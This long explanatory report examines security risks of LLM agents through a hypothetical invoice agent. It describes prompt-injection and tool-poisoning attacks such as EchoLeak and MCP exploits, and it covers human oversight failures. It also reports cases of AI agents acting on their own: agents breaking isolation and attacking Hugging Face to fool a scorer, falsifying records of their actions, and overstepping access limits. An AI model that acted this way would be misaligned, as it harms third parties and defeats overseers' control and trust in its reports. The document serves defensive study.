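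Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published their findings in June, and said it knew of no use against customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a working product. Willison regarded it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The attack was new mainly because the victim didn't need to do anything unusual.

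EchoLeak partly supports the view that established practice covers agents. The link filter and the list of approved sites are ordinary web security, and stricter versions would have contained the leak. Reddy and Gujral match each stage of the attack to existing NIST controls, such as least privilege and limits on where information can flow. But although those controls would have stopped the data from leaving, the email would still have steered the model. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips such links and images from incoming outside content, but attackers can look for other ways to get data out.

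In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers showed that a crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak data from a user's connected Gmail account. The data left from the service's own servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not detect the theft. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

These were demonstrations, and real incidents are harder to find. OWASP's August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications again puts prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. A vote by practitioners makes up three-quarters of the ranking's weight. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the rest comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability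 databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

OWASP explains the low count by saying that security teams work hard to counter injection, so few clear-cut cases reach the databases. That may be right, but the counts can't confirm it, because they would look the same if attackers had easier methods, or if victims saw a trusted agent in their logs and never found the planted text. The low count is therefore a reason to doubt claims that prompt injection is already a leading cause of loss, but it is little help in judging how exposed the invoice agent is.

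### How reliance widens the opening

#### Longer tasks

Each document the agent reads gives an attacker another opportunity. If it reads ten documents for each of 300 invoices a month, and one document in 10,000 contains a planted instruction that works, the chance of at least one successful injection is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^3,000, or about 26%, in a month and about 97% in a year. These numbers are invented, and real attackers choose their targets instead of striking at random, but a risk that seems negligible for one document may not be negligible for an agent that reads thousands.

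Planted text can also remain in an agent's context during a long task. An instruction the agent reads at step 3 can still be there at step 60, after the agent has opened a dozen contracts. The instruction may have been harmless at first because the agent had not yet read anything worth stealing.

#### Memory

If an agent has no memory, a planted instruction has to work before the session ends. If the agent can save the instruction, or a false statement derived from it, as a note, every later task that uses the note is exposed. Invicti describes OWASP's 2026 list as extending its entry on prompt injection to cover this persistence. Planted text in a shared document store similarly exposes every later task in which an agent retrieves it.

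In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated such an attack on Google's Gemini assistant. Instructions hidden in a document led Gemini to store false information in its long-term memory after a later action by the user. Google rated the risk low, partly because the attack needed the user to take part and Gemini notified users when its memory changed. Those protections are weaker for an agent that works overnight. A clerk who later deletes the planted email may also leave the agent's note in place.

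#### Tool descriptions

Each of an agent's tools comes with a description of what it does and how to use it. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The model receives the descriptions in the same sequence as the rest of its input, so they can carry instructions too.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) named this "tool poisoning" and demonstrated it on Cursor, a popular coding agent. The researchers built a tool that appeared only to add two numbers. Its description included instructions to read private files on the user's computer, including a key for logging in to other machines, and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. Cursor followed the instructions after asking the user for approval, but the approval window didn't show the key being sent to the tool.

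In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email tool and, separately, to a malicious arithmetic tool. The arithmetic tool's description contained false instructions about how to send email. Cursor then sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user specified a different recipient. This kind of attack can work even if the agent never uses the malicious tool, because the model receives the tool's description once the tool is connected.

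A tool's owner can change its description after users install it, so checking it once beforehand isn't enough. Invariant Labs recommends showing users the full descriptions, pinning each tool to a version that software can verify, and restricting the flow of data between tools from different sources. The company sells agent security products, but the first two measures don't require buying one.

Rankiteo's *Cursor, npm, Microsoft and Invariant Labs* describes a Microsoft scenario very close to that of the invoice agent. An attacker alters the description of a third-party tool that adds information to invoices. The agent then collects unpaid invoices and forwards them to an outside server as part of a routine task. It acts with the user's permissions and uses a tool the company has approved, so each step looks legitimate.

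#### Other agents

When agents share work, one agent's output becomes another's input. Suppose the company splits the invoice agent into three. One summarises emails, another checks the contracts, and a third writes to suppliers. Each has only one element of the trifecta. But if the first includes a planted request in its summary, the second may fetch the contract and the third may send it. Together they have the same weakness as the original agent, and a security team that assesses them one at a time could miss it.

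A planted instruction won't always work. The first agent might leave it out of the summary, or the second might recognise that it has nothing to do with the invoice. But a summary can also remove clues that would have raised suspicion, such as an odd sender or hidden text, so that the instruction looks like a request from the first agent. Passing only fixed fields between the agents, such as an invoice number and an amount, would block most planted instructions, but it would also discard the free text that the company bought its agent to understand.

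Researchers at PromptArmor showed how a second agent can supply a capability the first one lacks. Willison describes their attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Instructions in tiny type on a web page led the model to collect passwords and code from the user's files. The model then used a browser subagent, a helper that can visit websites, to send them to a malicious site.

### The comparison with deceived employees

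One objection is that people fall for planted instructions too. Fraudsters use social engineering, manipulating people into giving up information or access. A parameterised query stops a database from running data as commands, but companies have no equivalent safeguard for their accounts clerks. Instead, they limit what each clerk can do and check unusual requests. On this argument, agents need the same treatment and their weakness isn't new.

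Much of the comparison between agents and employees holds. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier because it was worded like a request to an employee, and some employees might have complied. According to SoftwareSeni, a vendor's blog, the security research group Unit 42 found that social-engineering methods made up 85% of the injection techniques it observed in real use. That figure is second-hand, but it fits the way EchoLeak worked. Precautions against fraud on staff also work well for agents. If a company confirms every change of bank details by calling a number it already has, the call protects it whether the false email deceived a clerk or an agent.

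Agents can also fall for attacks that would hardly work on a person. A clerk wouldn't hand over a private key because of an instruction printed on the back of a calculator, and wouldn't notice text in one-pixel type. Email fraud usually requires the victim to do something careless, but EchoLeak worked on an employee who was using Copilot normally and may never have opened the attacker's email.

The biggest difference is scale. Clerks vary in experience and temperament, so a story that convinces one may make another suspicious, and the suspicious one can warn the rest. But thousands of companies may run copies of the same model. An attacker can buy access to it, test different wordings in private until one works, and send that wording to all of those companies. The attack may still fail, because each company's instructions and tools differ and the model's output varies. Even so, the attacker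 learns far more from each test than a fraudster learns from telephoning one clerk.

Uniformity also helps defenders. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak protected every Copilot customer without any of them having to act, and no employer can retrain its whole staff that quickly. Until the vendor knows about an attack, however, all its customers are exposed to it.

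## The view that reliance weakens human oversight

Many defences against a hijacked agent depend on a person's check, such as a clerk approving a payment, reading a log or phoning a supplier to confirm new bank details. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have warned for more than forty years that people do this kind of checking badly, and get worse at it when the machine seldom fails. On this view, the supervisor is part of the attack surface, because a clerk who has stopped reading payment requests can approve a fraudulent one even if it isn't convincing.

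### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who saw operators as unreliable automated whatever they could and left people the rest. Operators still had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed, but they were losing the skill to run the process by hand because they no longer did so.

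Bainbridge cited laboratory studies showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and someone must notice when an alarm has stopped working. Operators won't watch closely for that either if the system has run acceptably for a long time. Some managers made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

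Bainbridge saw a "more serious irony" in the reason for automating. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then gives the operator what she called "an impossible task", checking that the computer does the job well. The computer weighs more factors, and faster, so the operator can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is also unclear which answer to accept when the operator and the computer disagree.

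The clerk who supervises the invoice agent is better off, because they can still open a contract and compare prices. But rechecking every invoice takes so much time that the company would lose most of what it gained by buying the agent. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

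Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, so Lisanne Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". In an industrial plant this concealment is unintended, but an attacker has reason to create it deliberately. If an agent settles a supplier's invoice while leaking a competitor's contract, it appears to the clerk to be working normally.

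### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists distinguish automation complacency from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where they do something wrong because the machine recommended it. For example, a clerk who stops opening invoices is complacent, while one who opens an invoice, sees an unfamiliar account number and approves the payment because the agent recommended it shows automation bias.

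Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constantly high or constantly low for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

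After about 20 minutes, participants using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

The constant group included people whose routine was constantly poor, so the experiment suggests that steadiness matters as well as quality. An agent that behaves much the same every day might lower its user's guard even if the user knows it makes mistakes. The second result suggests that competing work, more than laziness, draws attention away. It doesn't show that a clerk with no other duties could watch an agent all day, because the sessions lasted only about half an hour, the limit that Bainbridge gave. Few clerks would be in that position anyway, since companies buy agents partly to free people for other work.

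*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, also treats attention as central. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. A second human approver who sees the same recommendation may therefore add little protection.

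An agent's good performance lowers vigilance through ordinary learning. After several hundred checks that found nothing, a clerk reviewing the agent's payments correctly expects the next check to find nothing. Each check takes time, and other work produces visible results, so the clerk gives that work more attention. The clerk also learns to approve payments too readily, because a supplier complains within days if a genuine payment is blocked, whereas a fraudulent payment may go unnoticed for months.

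### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose an agent sends 10,000 requests for approval and one of them is hostile. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99.99% of the time but misses the hostile one. The table compares this reviewer with two others, assuming that reviewers take 30 seconds to read a request, always recognise the hostile one if they read it, and wrongly block 1% of the legitimate requests they read.

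| Reviewer | Correct decisions | Legitimate requests blocked | Chance of catching the attack | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 99.99% | 0 | 0% | None |
| Reads one request in 20, at random | 99.94% | About 5 | 5% | About 4 hours |
| Reads every request | 99.00% | About 100 | 100% | About 83 hours |

A manager who ranked these reviewers by accuracy or speed would put the careful one last, even though it is the only reliable one. Only about one in 101 of the requests the careful reviewer blocks is hostile. People tend to ignore alarms that are wrong that often, and colleagues may come to ignore the careful reviewer too.

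Experience doesn't correct this quickly. At a rate of one hostile request in 10,000, a reviewer who handles 100 requests a day will see one every 100 working days on average. The chance of seeing none in the first 1,000 requests is about 90%, so most reviewers will have settled into a routine before their first attack.

A company could make attacks seem less rare by adding harmless forgeries to the queue and telling the reviewer afterwards which items were forged. Bainbridge considered a similar idea for industrial plants, but thought that artificially raising the computer's failure rate would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting it. That objection is weaker here, because the company wants the reviewer to trust the agent somewhat less, and the tests needn't make the agent fail.

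### A hijacked teammate

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises three experiments in which teams flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew the aircraft and a photographer took the pictures. They communicated only by text.

In the first experiment, the researchers told half of 20 teams that the pilot was a computer, although it was another participant. This belief led them to plan less and photograph targets less efficiently than the other teams, but also to like the pilot more and report a lighter workload.

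The second experiment used 30 teams, ten of them with a real software pilot. The software pilot's human teammates asked for information more than they offered it. These teams handled unexpected problems about as well as ordinary human teams, but worse than teams whose human pilot followed a script for sharing information at the right moment.

In the third experiment, twenty teams flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions a week or two apart. Participants believed the pilot was a computer, but it was a trained experimenter using a restricted vocabulary. The teams faced automation failures, in which a display lost information, and autonomy failures, in which the pilot misunderstood messages or failed to anticipate what the team needed. Near the end of the last mission, the pilot was hijacked in a simulated cyber-attack and flew the drone towards a known threat site while claiming to be going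 somewhere else.

Demir and colleagues report that the teams did poorly against the attack but do not say how many overcame it. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) give a figure in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, which describes what appears to be the same experiment but with 22 teams. About nine teams (41%) overcame the attack, compared with 65% for automation failures and 64% for autonomy failures. McNeese and colleagues left two teams out of part of their analysis, which may explain why the two papers report different numbers of teams.

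This is a poor result, because during training the experimenters had shown the navigators the forbidden location and told them to raise the alarm if the drone headed there. A team only had to notice that the drone was off its route and send one message. But the attack came once, in the last ten minutes of the hardest mission, so tiredness and workload may account for part of the gap. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the lie, because no team faced a hijacked pilot that was open about its destination.

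The evidence on what distinguished successful teams is thin. Demir and colleagues compare two example teams. The better team overcame every failure, including the attack, and its members sent more messages during each one. The other team got through the automation failure by communicating, but communicated less after that. Its navigator took no part during the autonomy failure, and its photographer may not have known that the attack was happening.

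The researchers conclude that flexible communication helps teams recover. They measure rigidity as "determinism", which runs from 0% for a pattern of messages that never repeats to 100% for one that repeats perfectly. The better team scored 48% and the worse one 54%, but the paper describes the better team as "more rigid", which contradicts the measure. The simpler observation that members of the better team kept talking to each other when something went wrong doesn't depend on the determinism scores.

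Blind trust in the agent pilot doesn't explain the failures well. On a five-point scale, participants' desire for a good way to monitor the agent averaged 4.18, compared with 3.30 for their human teammate. McNeese and colleagues also found that trust in the agent fell from 4.09 after the first session to 3.54 after the second, although the second questionnaire followed the attack, which may have lowered the score. People can be wary of a machine and still fail to notice when it starts acting against them. Only experiments with real AI agents can show how often people stop them.

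### How an agent can mislead its own user

The drone teams had displays that could contradict the pilot's messages, but a clerk often has only the agent's own text, which an attacker who controls the agent can also influence. OWASP lists this danger as "human-agent trust exploitation".

Suppose a forged notice has led the invoice agent to change a supplier's account number. In its morning summary, the agent might report that it processed 42 invoices and updated supplier records where necessary. The summary could be accurate and still give the clerk no reason to look further. The attacker can also include an instruction not to mention the message, as the EchoLeak email to Copilot did.

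If the clerk does ask why the account changed, the model generates its answer from the same text that contains the forged notice. It may say that the supplier has moved to a new bank, and give the date. The model is repeating the attacker's story as a fact it found in the mailbox, which requires no intention to deceive. A clerk who would have distrusted the original email gets the same claim in the agent's familiar, even tone. Further questions may only produce more detail from the same source.

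A permission prompt is often the last obstacle to an attack. If the model writes the prompt's description, it can describe a change of bank account as a correction to a supplier record. It is safer for the surrounding software to generate the description, showing the old and new account numbers and the amount, provided the prompt includes everything that matters. In Invariant Labs' attack on Cursor, the approval window left out the private key that the agent was about to send. An attacker can also place the malicious request after forty routine ones, when the user is approving requests quickly.

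This kind of deception gets around least privilege. A company may prevent its agent from releasing payments, but a hijacked agent can still ask the finance manager to release one. The manager then becomes the confused deputy, and the payment system logs a valid approval by an authorised person.

In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Tidwell (2026), who works in the aerospace and defence industry, calls the human reviewer of a fast agent a "systemic vulnerability" for that industry. He considers any strategy a failure if it depends on a person spotting a 0.05 mm deviation in a 10,000-line log. In his hypothetical attack, instructions planted in a maintenance bulletin lead a manufacturing agent to alter the cooling of titanium ingots. The ingots pass standard inspection but have weaknesses that appear only under stress in flight.

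Tidwell would have people audit the rules that agents work under instead of individual actions. He would also plant decoy design files that no legitimate task requires, so that an agent opening one sets off an alarm. The decoys are a good answer to Bainbridge because they make one kind of failure obvious without anyone having to watch. His proposal to store the agent's written reasoning for investigators is weaker, because an attacker who steers the model can also influence that reasoning. Tidwell offers an opinion without data. His scheme still sends unusual requests to a human supervisor, but it would give that supervisor fewer decisions to make, which the research on divided attention suggests would help.

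### The case for checking less

Checking less can be a sensible use of time. If a clerk's time costs £30 an hour, reading a request for 30 seconds costs 25p. Suppose again that one request in 10,000 is hostile. If each successful attack costs £1,000, the expected loss per request is 10p, so reading costs more than it saves even if the clerk catches every attack. If each costs £50,000, the expected loss is £5, and reading saves more than it costs if the clerk catches more than one attack in 20. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might check every large payment and approve small ones unread.

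A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency, because the person may have looked as often as the task justified and been unlucky. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides a benchmark by calculating how often operators of a flight simulation should look at an automated task. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to earlier experiments, monitoring was more "expensive" among people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable, which suggests that at least some of their lapses were not efficient ways to save effort.

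The economic argument works better for accidents than for attacks. Leaving small payments unread doesn't make random errors in them more common, but a fraudster who discovers that payments under £1,000 go unread can send many of them. Checking a random sample would help, because the fraudster can't predict which payments the clerk will read. If the clerk reads one small payment in ten and recognises fraud on sight, a fraudster who sends 20 has about an 88% chance of being caught at least once, though probably after some of the money has gone.

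Some also hope that training can calibrate trust, so that people rely on a machine about as much as its reliability warrants. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested this on 30 teams in the same drone simulation, again with an experimenter posing as the software pilot. Ten teams received calibration training, in which the researchers told them that the agent was still in development and prone to malfunctions, and let them experience one in practice. Ten received coordination training, in which the pilot set an example by sharing and requesting essential information early. The other ten received only basic training. Every team then flew five 40-minute missions, with two failures in each of the last four.

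Among people given calibration training, agreement with the statement "I trusted the pilot" held steady through the failures, but a longer questionnaire showed no significant effect of the training. Their teams were no better at overcoming the agent's failures than teams with basic training. Coordination training improved the odds of overcoming those failures and made teams faster at photographing targets. The result surprised Johnson and colleagues, who had expected the training to help with broken displays and communication links, where it made no difference.

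The agent's failures included a simulated hijacking, in which the pilot again sent deceptive messages, but the published analysis combines it with two cases of simple misunderstanding. In those two, the team mainly had to keep sending the correct information until the pilot understood. The improvement may therefore come more from persistence with a confused teammate than from skill at catching a deceptive one. It is also consistent with the 2010 review's finding that training fails to prevent automation bias, because the successful training changed how people shared information, not how sceptically they examined the machine's advice.

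At the building-supplies company, the nearest equivalent would be a habit of passing information on early. A clerk who saw a changed account number would tell the finance manager at once, even if the agent had already given a plausible reason for the change.

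## The view that agents can cause breaches without an attacker

Suppose the building-supplies company tells its invoice agent to clear the queue by Friday, but one payment still needs approval from the finance manager, who is on holiday. While looking for a contract, the agent finds the manager's password in an old email, logs in as the manager and releases the payment. Nobody planted an instruction, and the invoice may be genuine. The company has still suffered a breach, because the agent used the password and moved the money without authorization.

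Security teams call an employee who does this a malicious insider. Insiders are harder to stop than outsiders because they already have a valid login, they know where the company keeps things, and most of what they do looks like normal work. An agent has the same advantages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the phrase "insider threat" for an agent that an attacker has compromised. People who hold the fourth view of agent risk think an agent can cause a breach even without an attacker.

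The comparison is weakest on motive, since an agent has no debts and no grudge against its employer. But an agent also lacks the fear of dismissal or prosecution that restrains many employees.

### Specification gaming

An agent games its specification when it meets its stated target in a way that defeats the target's purpose. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime (the share of time the system is running) might disable security updates because installing them means rebooting.

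Suppose a server reboots for ten minutes a month to install updates, giving it an uptime of about 99.98%. An agent that skips the updates raises uptime to 100%, a gain of about 0.02 percentage points, and leaves the server with every flaw they would have fixed. No sensible administrator would accept that trade, but the uptime target doesn't penalize it. If an attacker later exploits one of those flaws, they will have had no part in creating the opening.

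Least privilege would prevent this only if someone had foreseen the shortcut. The agent could also take other shortcuts, such as rejecting each update as faulty or changing how the system measures uptime.

Training can strengthen the habit. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends on the result, not on how the model got it. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a test website with a particular "updated" time. The website gave the agent no way to set the time, so it took administrator control of the machine, changed the time from there, and received full credit. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the model behind most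 of the breach.

OpenAI calls the problem "reward hacking" and says it fixes most of the cases it finds. It also says that users sometimes want an unexpected shortcut, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones in training. A clerk would be pleased if the invoice agent found a missing order number in an old email, but alarmed if it used a password it found there.

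### The Hugging Face breach

#### The task

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, other methods counted as failure.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified vulnerability didn't allow an attack. ExploitGym's creators estimated that roughly 30–40% were impossible, while OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%).

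From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and some agents ran for days. Most of the agents later involved in the breach ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability.

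#### What the agents did

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the records at OpenAI's offices for METR, with help from the research organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, assigned one another work and built common tools. Some also reached the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed.

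About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained internal credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

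#### Why they did it

A "motive" here means a pattern in the reasoning the models wrote out before they acted. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the motive of most agents was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. These agents had already worked out how to generate the flags without attacking the programs, but had inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would check how each agent obtained its flag. They aimed to find a way past this check in files on Hugging Face.

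Hundreds of agents attacked another company to defeat a check that OpenAI wasn't running. According to the investigators, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had generated.

OpenAI's report offers the simpler explanation that the agents were looking for the answers. The evidence allows for both motives. The investigators had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and it found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues add that they had no time to check the sorting closely and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

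A company can defend against an agent that is trying to get answers by keeping the answers away from it, but an agent that is trying to satisfy its checker has a reason to interfere with the checker. In the invoice agent's case, the checker is the clerk, the approval rules and the log. The inquiry found signs of such interference in about 7% of the transcripts, where agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions. All the examples were small tests. The agents' reasoning showed that they meant to deceive the automatic scorer, and it hardly ever mentioned deceiving people.

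The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that blocked a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, although the second was probably involved in the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours before the attack joined it. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

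#### How people found out

The warning signs began two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another and reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team sees some of this. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to agents in an ExploitGym test. The on-call team advises that the test can continue. |
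| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents causes an outage. OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and repairs it. |
| 7 July | Cyber testing resumes. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, and Hugging Face shuts them out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals agents attacking the company's own systems. |
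| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connects the two events. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of these signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response. The victim therefore detected the breach before OpenAI, the agents' operator, which discovered it through an alert about something else.

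The episode looked like a crime to the people defending Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers throughout to an attacker, guesses that the attacker was using either a manipulated commercial model or an unrestricted free one, and says the company had reported the matter to law enforcement. Its security software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, had flagged the intrusion. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests, so they used a model on their own machines.

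#### How reliable the inquiry is

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, so AI agents did most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them. The number of participants and the course of events rest on records they could cross-check, but their account of motives deserves more caution.

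### Other cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. The search covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

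Anthropic's breaches had a different cause from OpenAI's. *Anthropic's Claude AI models breached three real companies during cybersecurity tests* (Tolomia, 2026) explains that the test environment Anthropic used with an outside partner was connected to the internet by mistake. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Mexico Business News) reports that all three models wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation. Their task was to break into computers, and they broke into those of real companies. The first of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic had identified all of them by 24 July, after a review that began on 23 July.

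These errors call for different remedies. Better isolation, or a reliable way to recognise real systems, might have prevented the Anthropic incidents. Most of OpenAI's agents had already written that Hugging Face was real and off limits, so telling them this would have given them no new information.

Breaches like these are not necessarily limited to one company's models. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. They link to an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, about unsanctioned behaviour in its cyber tests.

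Three further examples come from ordinary work, and so bear more directly on the invoice agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes actions that Claude attempted inside the company and that an action classifier, a separate model that vets each step, blocked:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
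- During a long session, Claude tried to shut down programs across about two thousand units of a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors.
- Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

No one had asked for any of these, and no outsider was involved. The first would have been a data leak, and the third would have left a dangerous permission for someone else to find. Anthropic chose the examples to promote the feature that blocked them, and doesn't say how many others there were or how many got through. They still show the same pattern as the larger cases, in which an agent meets an obstacle, or has a job that a modest step would finish, and goes well beyond the request.

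### Why a code review wouldn't find the fault

These events differ from ordinary software bugs. A bug is a fault in instructions that a programmer wrote. It may stay hidden for years, but it is in the code the whole time, and a careful enough reviewer could find it before the program runs. If the old invoice script had ever logged in as the finance manager, some line in it would have contained the command to do so.

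The software around an agent has no line of code that specifies each action, because the model chooses its actions during the task. OpenAI's agents chose to search for Hugging Face credentials on 9 and 10 July, in response to a blocked task and to messages that other agents had written hours before. A reviewer reading the code on 7 July could not have found that step, because the agents had not yet chosen it. Inspecting the model wouldn't have helped either, because it consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a plan.

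Testing has limits too. If the invoice agent handles 1,000 test invoices without overstepping, the company can be 95% confident that the agent oversteps on fewer than about 0.3% of similar invoices. At 300 invoices a month, that still allows for up to ten or eleven incidents a year. The calculation also assumes that real invoices resemble the test ones. OpenAI's agents behaved as they did when a task was impossible and they could reach other agents, and a tester might not have thought to try that combination.

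A code reviewer could have found some of the weaknesses that made the breaches possible. The agents exploited flaws in ordinary software, and the internet connection in Anthropic's tests was an ordinary mistake. Fixing these weaknesses is worthwhile because agents can no longer use them, but the next agent may find others.

A script that can't find a file stops and reports an error, while an agent looks for another route, which is what customers pay for. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and that those allowed to work longer were more likely to join the message exchange. The 22% of tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in it.

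The risk seems to be greatest when an agent can't finish its task by legitimate means, so the company should watch the invoice agent most closely when it handles disputed or incomplete invoices. It could also let the agent return an invoice as unsolvable without counting this as a failure. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they had no user to notify. Nobody has shown that a reporting channel would have changed their behaviour, but providing one takes little effort.

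### Objections

Some of the agents may have been following instructions from other agents. On the board, agents assigned tasks, appealed to the common good and pressed reluctant agents to keep their promises. Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have treated these messages as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in some settings. Text from another agent is untrusted content, so the spread of the attack from one agent to hundreds looks much like prompt injection without a human author. This explanation accounts less well for why the first few agents began than for why so many others joined.

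The Hugging Face case can also support the view that agent security is a matter of established practice, since shared credentials, an unsafe internal service and an alert that staff didn't act on are familiar failings. But OpenAI's agents did most of their damage with access that nobody had granted them. OpenAI concludes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain as important as ever, but that no single control should count as fully reliable, because agents may find previously unknown flaws.

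The word "malicious" is also open to question. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved with some caution. That seems fair and may affect how developers retrain a model, but Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

The most serious objection is that these cases may reveal little about normal use. The breaches at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure happened in tests in which models were told to attack computers. OpenAI had removed its safeguards, and the model behind most of the activity isn't on sale. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products made models over a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. A second model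 that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

These results are encouraging, but they come from the company that makes the product and concern one kind of task. A hundredfold reduction is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. If an agent would otherwise overstep in one task in 100, it would still overstep in one in 10,000, and a large firm could run that many tasks in a week. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale, took part in the breach, although with its usual filters off. One of the METR investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. That claim is about what more capable models might do, not how often today's agents misbehave.

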